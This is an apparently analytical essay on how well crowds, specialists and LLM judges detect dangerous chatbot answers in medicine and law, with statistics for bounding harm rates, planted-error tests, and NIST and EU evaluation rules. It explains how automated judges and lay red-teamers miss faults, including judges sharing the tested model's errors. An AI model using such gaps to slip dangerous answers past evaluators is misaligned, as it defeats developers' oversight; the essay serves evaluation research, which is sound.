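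An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. In a discouraging early test, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same job as their human judges. It did worse than laypeople on HealthQA, better on LiveQA and about the same on MedicationQA, with macro-F1 scores of 0.57, 0.52 and 0.55. By the same rough calculation as for the human judges, GPT-4 caught about 47% of the faulty HealthQA answers, compared with 59% for laypeople. Adding experts' reasoning to the prompt raised its macro-F1 by an average of 6.3%, but it still scored below the experts.

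These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 was released in 2023. *MedHal* (2025), a larger test of the same skill, reports a macro-F1 of 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. That is higher than the 0.70 of Agarwal and colleagues' experts, but the answers and faults were different, so the numbers don't show that the model would beat those experts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable result for the leading models of late 2026. They know far more medicine than GPT-4 did and are probably better judges, but it is unclear by how much.

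More knowledge also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a study by Feier and colleagues, GPT-5 graded medical replies too generously when they were sympathetic but lacked a safety step. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including the best available models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Telling a judge to act as a scientist or letting it look up relevant literature made little difference.

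Training on the scientists' ratings did help. A fairly small model trained this way beat the leading models by up to 27% and was almost as consistent as human peer reviewers. Rating an idea's novelty is partly a matter of taste, so this is weak evidence about spotting a wrong drug dose. Still, it suggests that a developer should spend some of its budget for experts on ratings to train the automated judge.

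### Why automated grading looked good in one study and bad in another

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report some of the closest agreement between automated labels and experts. They built a filter for harmful requests and replies in finance, medicine and law, along with a test set of 2,275 items. One medical item asks how to give a patient an enema using a nutrition solution made for injection into a vein. The reply is an orderly list of steps and sterile equipment, and only someone who knows what the solution is for would see the risk of infection and injury.

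Choi and colleagues had three language models from different developers label every item. Each model wrote out its reasoning, then chose one of 13 kinds of harm or marked the item harmless. The researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same label. Several team members with banking experience then checked the financial items. Their agreement with the models' labels had a kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for replies.

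But the specialists checked only the 964 financial items. No doctor or lawyer checked the other 1,311, and Choi and colleagues infer from the financial result that those labels are reliable too. The specialists were also reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the items themselves. The dataset already excluded items on which the models disagreed, and those were probably the hardest. The replies either complied with a request or refused it, and a refusal is easy to recognise without any knowledge of banking. The two figures are good evidence that models can sort harmful requests and replies from harmless ones at scale, but much weaker evidence that they can detect fluent errors in answers to innocent questions.

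General-purpose filters did very badly on the same test. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score below 1%, so it missed nearly all the harmful requests. Some other filters caught more harmful requests after an attacker had disguised them. Choi and colleagues suspect that these filters detected the disguise rather than the harm, much as a lay tester may react to alarming words.

The Polish exam study looks like a direct contradiction. The official committee failed three judgments that language models wrote for the National Board of Appeal's qualifying exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4o grade them, giving it the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

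| Judgment written by | Total from committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three scripts comfortably. It barely distinguished the worst script from the best, although the committee thought the Bielik judgment deserved outright disqualification. GPT-4o and the committee differed by only one point on language and style for the two better scripts; the large gap was in their marks for the law itself. Three scripts are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model, but an error of 28 points out of 30 on every script is hard to attribute to chance.

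Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, used GPT-4o for a similar purpose in South Korea and got a much better result. They collected questions about fire-safety law that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, and the agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered the questions, then compared each of its own answers with the official one and marked it right or wrong. Two of the researchers also marked the answers by hand.

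The judge agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of the answers (kappa about 0.74). It wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%. Since the researchers considered 28% of the answers incorrect, the judge missed only about 3% of the incorrect answers (0.9 out of 28) but failed 15% of the correct ones (10.8 out of 72). Many of these false alarms came from brief official answers, because the judge tended to mark down a reply that gave more detail than the official one, even when the detail was right.

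The difference between the two tasks probably explains most of the contrast. In Korea, the judge only had to decide whether an answer agreed with a short official one. In Poland, it had to follow an argument through a long document and decide whether each provision supported the point it was cited for. The Korean researchers, who were not legal experts, could grade the answers because they had the official ones beside them, so the study shows that a model can match careful lay readers at comparing texts, not that either could replace a lawyer.

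Red teaming more often resembles the Polish task. The Korean method could save specialists a lot of time on a fixed set of questions they have answered in advance, but it would not help with the unforeseen questions that are the reason to use a crowd.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model

A developer that uses its own best model as the judge, because it is cheap and readily available, may get lenient judgments. Karp and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges were biased towards text written by language models. Even the best models fall short of a professional's standard in some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, regularly gives models tasks from its own work and holds them to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026 scored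 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another test, in which none of the six models met the standard.

This was office work, not safety testing, but a model that falls short of a professional's standard may also fail to detect when another model falls short.

Automated judges aren't always lenient, though. In the Korean study, GPT-4o had the official answer to compare with its own wrong answers, and it rarely passed them. In the Polish study, it marked all three models generously but gave its highest mark to a rival company's model, so it was not simply favouring its own company's work.

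A factual error shared by the chatbot and the judge is more dangerous than a general bias in the judge, because the judge then has no basis for flagging the answer. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone after a paracetamol overdose because of an error about the drug, a judge with the same error will approve the answer however strictly it grades. Nine copies of that judge would approve it too, so voting among them adds almost nothing.

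Let s be the share of the tested model's dangerous answers that come from mistakes the judge shares, and let d be the judge's detection rate on the rest. Then:

detection rate = (1 − s) × d

With s = 0.4 and d = 0.9, the judge catches 54 of 100 dangerous answers. If the developer fixes those, 46 remain, and the judge can't detect 40 of them. In the next round the judge will flag very little, and the model will look much safer than it is. Testing the judge on other models' errors, or on errors that researchers planted, measures d but not s.

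Choosing a judge from another company should reduce s, which is why Choi and colleagues took their three models from different companies. It won't reduce s to zero, because companies train on much of the same text, and chatbots from different companies have given the same wrong answers about Indian contract law.

The benefit of combining lay testers with an automated judge also depends on whether they miss the same faults. If laypeople can't detect a third of the faults, the judge can't detect a fifth, and these failures are independent, about 7% of the faults escape both. If laypeople also can't detect any of the faults that the judge misses, 20% escape. Some overlap is likely, because both laypeople and automated judges favour confident, well-organised answers.

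Nobody appears to have measured s for medical, legal or chemical advice, though a developer with access to specialists could. The specialists would confirm two sets of dangerous answers, similar in subject and difficulty, one from the tested model and one from unrelated models. If the judge caught 85% of the unrelated models' answers but only 50% of the tested model's, the most likely reason would be that the judge and the tested model make some of the same mistakes.

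## What can a clean result from a crowd certify?

Suppose lay testers read 3,000 of a chatbot's medical answers and find nothing dangerous. The developer would like to use this result to certify the chatbot, which means making a claim about how often it gives dangerous answers, with a known margin of error. The strength of that claim depends on what share of dangerous answers the testers would have noticed.

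### When nobody finds anything

Let d now stand for the true share of answers that are dangerous, and s for the testers' detection rate. An answer drawn at random from ordinary use is dangerous with probability d, and a tester who reads a dangerous answer flags it with probability s. Each answer therefore has a probability of sd of producing a correct flag. If the n answers are independent of one another:

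P(no correct flags) = (1 − sd)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on d is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. If d were any higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − sd) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When sd is small, ln(1 − sd) is close to −sd, so:

upper limit on d ≈ 3 / (ns)

For a perfect judge, s is 1 and the limit is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Dividing by s extends the rule to judges who miss some dangerous answers. The table shows the limits for 3,000 answers.

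| Detection rate (s) | 95% upper limit on dangerous answers (d) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |

If the developer doesn't know s, a clean result puts no upper bound on the share of answers that are dangerous. Even if all 3,000 were dangerous, testers who noticed one in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of flagging none.

The medical studies give very different values for s. Lay readers rejected 58% of the inaccurate replies in Denecke and Gabarron's study, which would put the limit at 0.17%, but only 13% of the low-accuracy answers in Shekar and colleagues' study, which would put it at 0.77%. Nobody appears to have published a lay detection rate for legal or chemical advice, so a clean result from a crowd sets no limit in either field.

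Testers will flag some sound answers, and a specialist has to dismiss those flags before anyone can call the result clean. The specialist may also dismiss some correct flags. If testers flag 40% of dangerous answers and the specialist confirms 80% of those flags, the whole process catches 32% of dangerous answers (s = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32).

A low limit can also allow a lot of harm. A chatbot that gives a million medical answers a day could stay within the 0.11% limit and still give 1,100 dangerous answers a day.

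### When the crowd does raise flags

A developer may want to estimate d from the testers' flags without paying specialists to check them. Let q be the share of all answers that testers flag, and f their false-alarm rate. Some flags fall on dangerous answers and the rest on sound ones:

q = sd + f(1 − d)

Solving for d gives:

d = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Suppose testers flag 20% of answers and detect 40% of the dangerous ones.

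| False-alarm rate (f) | Estimated share that is dangerous (d) |
|---|---|
| 16% | 17% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% |

The developer would have to know f very precisely to choose between these rows. Testing the crowd on 500 answers known to be sound would give f a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, enough to move the estimate of d anywhere from zero to 21%. The 20% flag rate has its own margin of error, about 1.4 points for 3,000 answers. Dividing that by s − f, which is 0.22 in the middle row, gives a margin of 6.5 points on d.

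If s equals f, the flags carry no information. Testers who flag 20% of dangerous answers and 20% of sound ones will flag 20% of any set, however many of its answers are dangerous.

Real crowds can come close to this. Based on rough estimates from Agarwal and colleagues' results, laypeople flagged 47% of the faulty LiveQA answers and 39% of the sound ones. Because these rates differ by only 8 points, a one-point error in q moves the estimate of d by about 12 points. On the simpler HealthQA questions, where laypeople flagged 59% of the faulty answers and 9% of the sound ones, the same error moves it by two points.

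Specialists can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged answers. In the middle row, testers would flag 600 of 3,000 answers, and specialists who made no mistakes would confirm about 109. Dividing 109 by ns gives 9% again, and this calculation doesn't require f.

Specialists could also read a random 300 of the 2,400 answers that the testers approved. If they found 20 dangerous ones, that would imply about 160 among all the approved answers and 269 in total, or 9% of the 3,000. The developer doesn't need to know s in advance, because this method estimates it (109 out of 269, or 41%). It works less well when danger is rare, because the 300 answers will probably contain no dangerous ones. Even a perfect specialist who found none could only put an upper limit of 1% on the share of approved answers that are dangerous.

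### Did the crowd read the right answers?

The formulas apply only to the kind of use the answers came from. Red-teamers write questions to make a model fail, so the answers they collect are not a sample of ordinary use. The 35% success rate in Anthropic's 2022 exercise doesn't measure how often an ordinary user of that assistant would have received a harmful reply. A clean result from attacks doesn't show that ordinary use is safe either, because a model may refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still give a pregnant woman bad advice about ibuprofen.

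NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. Field tests observe people using a system under realistic conditions, and NIST says that field tests with many users can help estimate how likely the system is to cause harm in everyday use. NIST does not say this about red teaming, and it warns that attempts to get around a model's safeguards "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks".

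Even a sample of harmless questions leaves out the ones that nobody thought to ask. Let c be the share of real use that the tested questions represent, and L the upper limit on d within that share. In the worst case, every answer outside it is dangerous:

overall upper limit = c × L + (1 − c)

If c is 95% and L is 0.25%, the overall limit is 5.2%, and nearly all of that comes from the untested 5%. This worst case is unrealistic, but the crowd's result can't rule it out. The untested share may also be much larger than 5%, since advice made up less than 1% of the conversations in the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises. A crowd could read thousands of medical answers without anyone asking what can replace chloride.

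Answers from the same tester also tend to resemble one another, as when Anthropic's workers reused a template. Survey statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of answers per tester, and r measures how alike one tester's answers are, from 0 to 1. If 50 testers each contribute 60 answers and r is just 0.05, the 3,000 answers provide about as much information as 760 independent ones. With a detection rate of 40%, the upper limit rises from 0.25% to about 1%. The correction is only approximate when nobody has found anything dangerous, but it shows that hiring more testers can be better than collecting more answers from the same ones.

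An average rate is less useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The attacker might not recognise the dangerous answer, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

### What official texts ask of evaluators

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". Officials in the United States and the European Union have since specified in different ways who should do it.

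The NIST guidance divides red teaming into four types:

- Members of the public test a system using their own experience.
- Experts test it in a field such as medicine or biotechnology.
- The two groups work together when specialists are hard to recruit.
- A generative AI system works with people, who may or may not be specialists.

The guidance describes the quality of the results as "related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself", and recommends further analysis before an organisation acts on them. But in its example of the public and experts working together, the experts "modify or verify the prompts". A specialist who improves a lay tester's question about chest pain will help elicit dangerous answers, but someone still has to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

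The guidance is voluntary and accompanies NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the agency is revising. As of mid-2026, the July 2024 version of the guidance was still current.

NIST (2025) separated testing from judging in its ARIA pilot evaluation. Red-teamers and ordinary users held conversations with AI applications, and seven annotators then judged 508 of the conversations. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. A red-team exercise that offers only "flag" or "approve" would hide those 111 uncertain judgments, which are the ones a specialist most needs to see.

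The ARIA tasks covered television spoilers, meal planning and travel. Spoilers represented dangerous or private information, and false travel directions represented confident errors in general. This made the pilot safe to run, but an annotator can check a route to Baltimore much more easily than a drug interaction. In the three published examples, annotators' scores implied more risk than the red-teamers' impressions did. The two groups answered different questions, so the difference doesn't show who judged better.

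The EU's text is stricter about qualifications. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, and CSET describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Any of three qualifications can indicate this:

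- A relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience.
- A published evaluation method for that risk that has passed peer review or is in wide use.
- Three years of work in a directly relevant field.

Companies must also use independent outside evaluators with "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk". They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search and find nobody suitable. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations, compared with the 50 minutes contestants had at DEF CON.

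These rules would exclude most crowdworkers from judging, but only for certain dangers. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must look for other serious risks, including risks to public health, but these count only if they are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A chatbot's bad advice on a rental contract probably falls outside the code, and most of its bad medical advice may too. A company could therefore follow the code and still rely on a crowd to judge both kinds of advice.

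The code's standards for evidence are closer to what the 3/(ns) bound requires. Evaluations need "external validity", meaning that their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and "internal validity", which companies can show with large samples, for example, or by reporting how far annotators agree. But neither this list nor NIST's account of red teaming mentions measuring how many dangerous answers an evaluator misses. A toxicologist with a PhD would meet the code's suggested qualifications even if nobody had measured s, the share of dangerous answers that the toxicologist catches.

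In July 2026, companies that had signed the code were still discussing with the EU's AI Office how to carry out its safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

### How often do researchers say who judged?

Outsiders can't even guess at s without knowing who read the answers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled, rated or written text.

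Papers gave the annotators' level of expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but that figure counts every task that seemed to need no special knowledge, such as rating whether a headline is attractive. The table leaves those tasks out.

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where expertise could matter | 318 | 1,288 |
| Paper did not state the level of expertise | 108 (34%) | 253 (20%) |

Reporting has improved, but recent papers still left out the annotators' expertise for one in five of the tasks where it could matter. Across all tasks, papers mentioned annotator training for only 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output, which is closer to red teaming, generally gave less detail than studies that used them to build a dataset.

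These numbers are approximate. When two of the researchers independently read the same paper, they agreed on the annotators' level of expertise only 52% of the time, and they often disagreed because the paper was vague. The survey covers academic papers, and companies' reports on their own red teaming may disclose more or less.

Disclosing expertise is only a start, because a job title doesn't show how often someone detects dangerous answers. Some researchers test their annotators with questions that have known answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found some form of quality control after annotation in 24% of tasks from 2022 to 2025, a category that includes these questions, attention checks and the removal of poor work. Researchers commonly use such checks to decide whose labels to discard. A developer could also use questions with known answers to measure s.

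### Measuring detection with planted errors

A developer can measure s by mixing answers that specialists have judged dangerous into the testers' ordinary work, without telling the testers which answers were planted. Software engineers have used a similar method since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills proposed planting known bugs in a program to estimate how many unknown ones remained. If testers catch 40 of 100 planted answers, s is about 40%. If they also catch 12 dangerous answers that nobody planted, the total number of unplanted dangerous answers is probably around 30 (12 / 0.4).

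The estimate of s has its own margin of error. Catching 40 out of 100 is compatible with a detection rate of about 30% to 50%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can use the low end of that range and replace the 3 in the formula with 3.7, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each step. A clean result from 3,000 answers then gives an upper limit of about 0.4% instead of 0.25%.

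Each field needs its own set of planted errors, since a crowd that catches 40% of medical errors may catch almost no legal ones. If testers catch none of 100 planted legal errors, their detection rate for legal errors could be zero, so their approval can't certify that the other legal answers are sound.

The detection rate, s, can also change when the developer repairs the model. Suppose 30 of 3,000 answers are dangerous, and ten of those contain a fault that no lay tester can see. Testers catch 60% of the other 20, so s is 40% overall. The developer then fixes every fault that testers can see, and the crowd finds nothing in a new set of 3,000 answers. The developer calculates an upper limit of 0.25% using the old value of s, but about ten answers in the new set, or 0.33%, are still dangerous. A developer therefore has to measure s again after each round of repairs, using dangerous answers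 from the repaired model.

As in the sandwiching experiment proposed earlier, the dangerous answers should preferably come from the model under test. They should include answers that omit critical information, which are tempting to skip because an invented fact is much easier to plant.

Testers may be more alert when errors are common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading advice is a different task, but the result suggests that a test set full of planted errors will exaggerate s. Mixing 100 planted answers into 10,000 ordinary ones would be more realistic but more expensive.

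### Who should do which job, and what would it cost?

The evidence suggests a division of labour:

- Crowds elicit answers. For claims about ordinary use, the developer also needs a random sample of real questions.
- Specialists judge the flagged answers and a random sample of the approved ones.
- Planted errors measure how much the crowd misses in each field.

Whether this saves money depends on the crowd. Suppose a developer wants to show that no more than 0.1% of a chatbot's medical answers are dangerous. Each reading costs $1 from a lay tester and $30 from a specialist, and preparing 100 planted answers costs $12,000. Specialists recognise 80% of dangerous answers, whether they read them first or check a lay tester's flag. Lay testers wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. The table shows what a clean result would cost at these invented prices.

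| First readers | Answers needed | First reading | Checking flags | Planted answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 3,750 | $113,000 | – | $12,000 | $125,000 |
| Crowd that detects 40% | 9,375 | $9,000 | $14,000 | $12,000 | $35,000 |
| Crowd that detects 5% | 75,000 | $75,000 | $113,000 | $12,000 | $200,000 |

The better crowd cuts the cost by almost three-quarters even though it misses most dangerous answers. The worse crowd flags dangerous and sound answers equally often, so its flags amount to a random sample. Specialists must then read 3,750 answers, as many as they would have read without the crowd, so the $75,000 spent on it is wasted.

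False alarms can also use up the savings. At the rates estimated for laypeople on LiveQA (47% for detection and 39% for false alarms), the total would be about $113,000. All these figures leave out the uncertainty in s, and accounting for it would raise the number of answers needed. The developer would also have to pay again for law and for chemistry, and pay at least part of the cost again for each new model.

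A strict division of labour would waste some of what specialists know. A lay tester who doesn't notice that an answer about chest pain is slightly wrong won't ask the follow-up question that would expose a worse error. Specialists should therefore hold some of the conversations themselves, as the clinicians did in the medical exercises.

Testing a crowd with planted answers mostly doesn't work for help with weapons, because a developer can't measure whether lay testers recognise working instructions for a chemical weapon without giving them the instructions. Crowds can still try to get past the model's refusals, but vetted specialists have to judge the answers. Planting answers also requires specialists who can recognise the dangers. Specialists disagree often enough that at least two should confirm each planted answer, and nobody can plant an error that no specialist knows about.

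Companies may also have little wish to run such a programme properly. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied how 17 people who work in or near red teaming in China described their jobs, and identified resistance and inertia inside organisations as obstacles. Drawing on earlier research, they warn that red teaming can become a formality, and that companies worried about their reputations have reasons not to publish the results. They also cite a study in which experts in a field often ended up just collecting data, with little say in decisions. Specialists in a red-team exercise could likewise end up supplying planted answers and grades while someone else decides whether the chatbot is safe to release.

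Publishing s could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. A company that reports only "no dangerous answers found" sounds safer than one that adds that its testers missed 60% of the planted errors, though only the second company's report lets outsiders calculate a limit. If regulators or customers required every developer to publish its testers' detection rate, the first company would have to measure its own.
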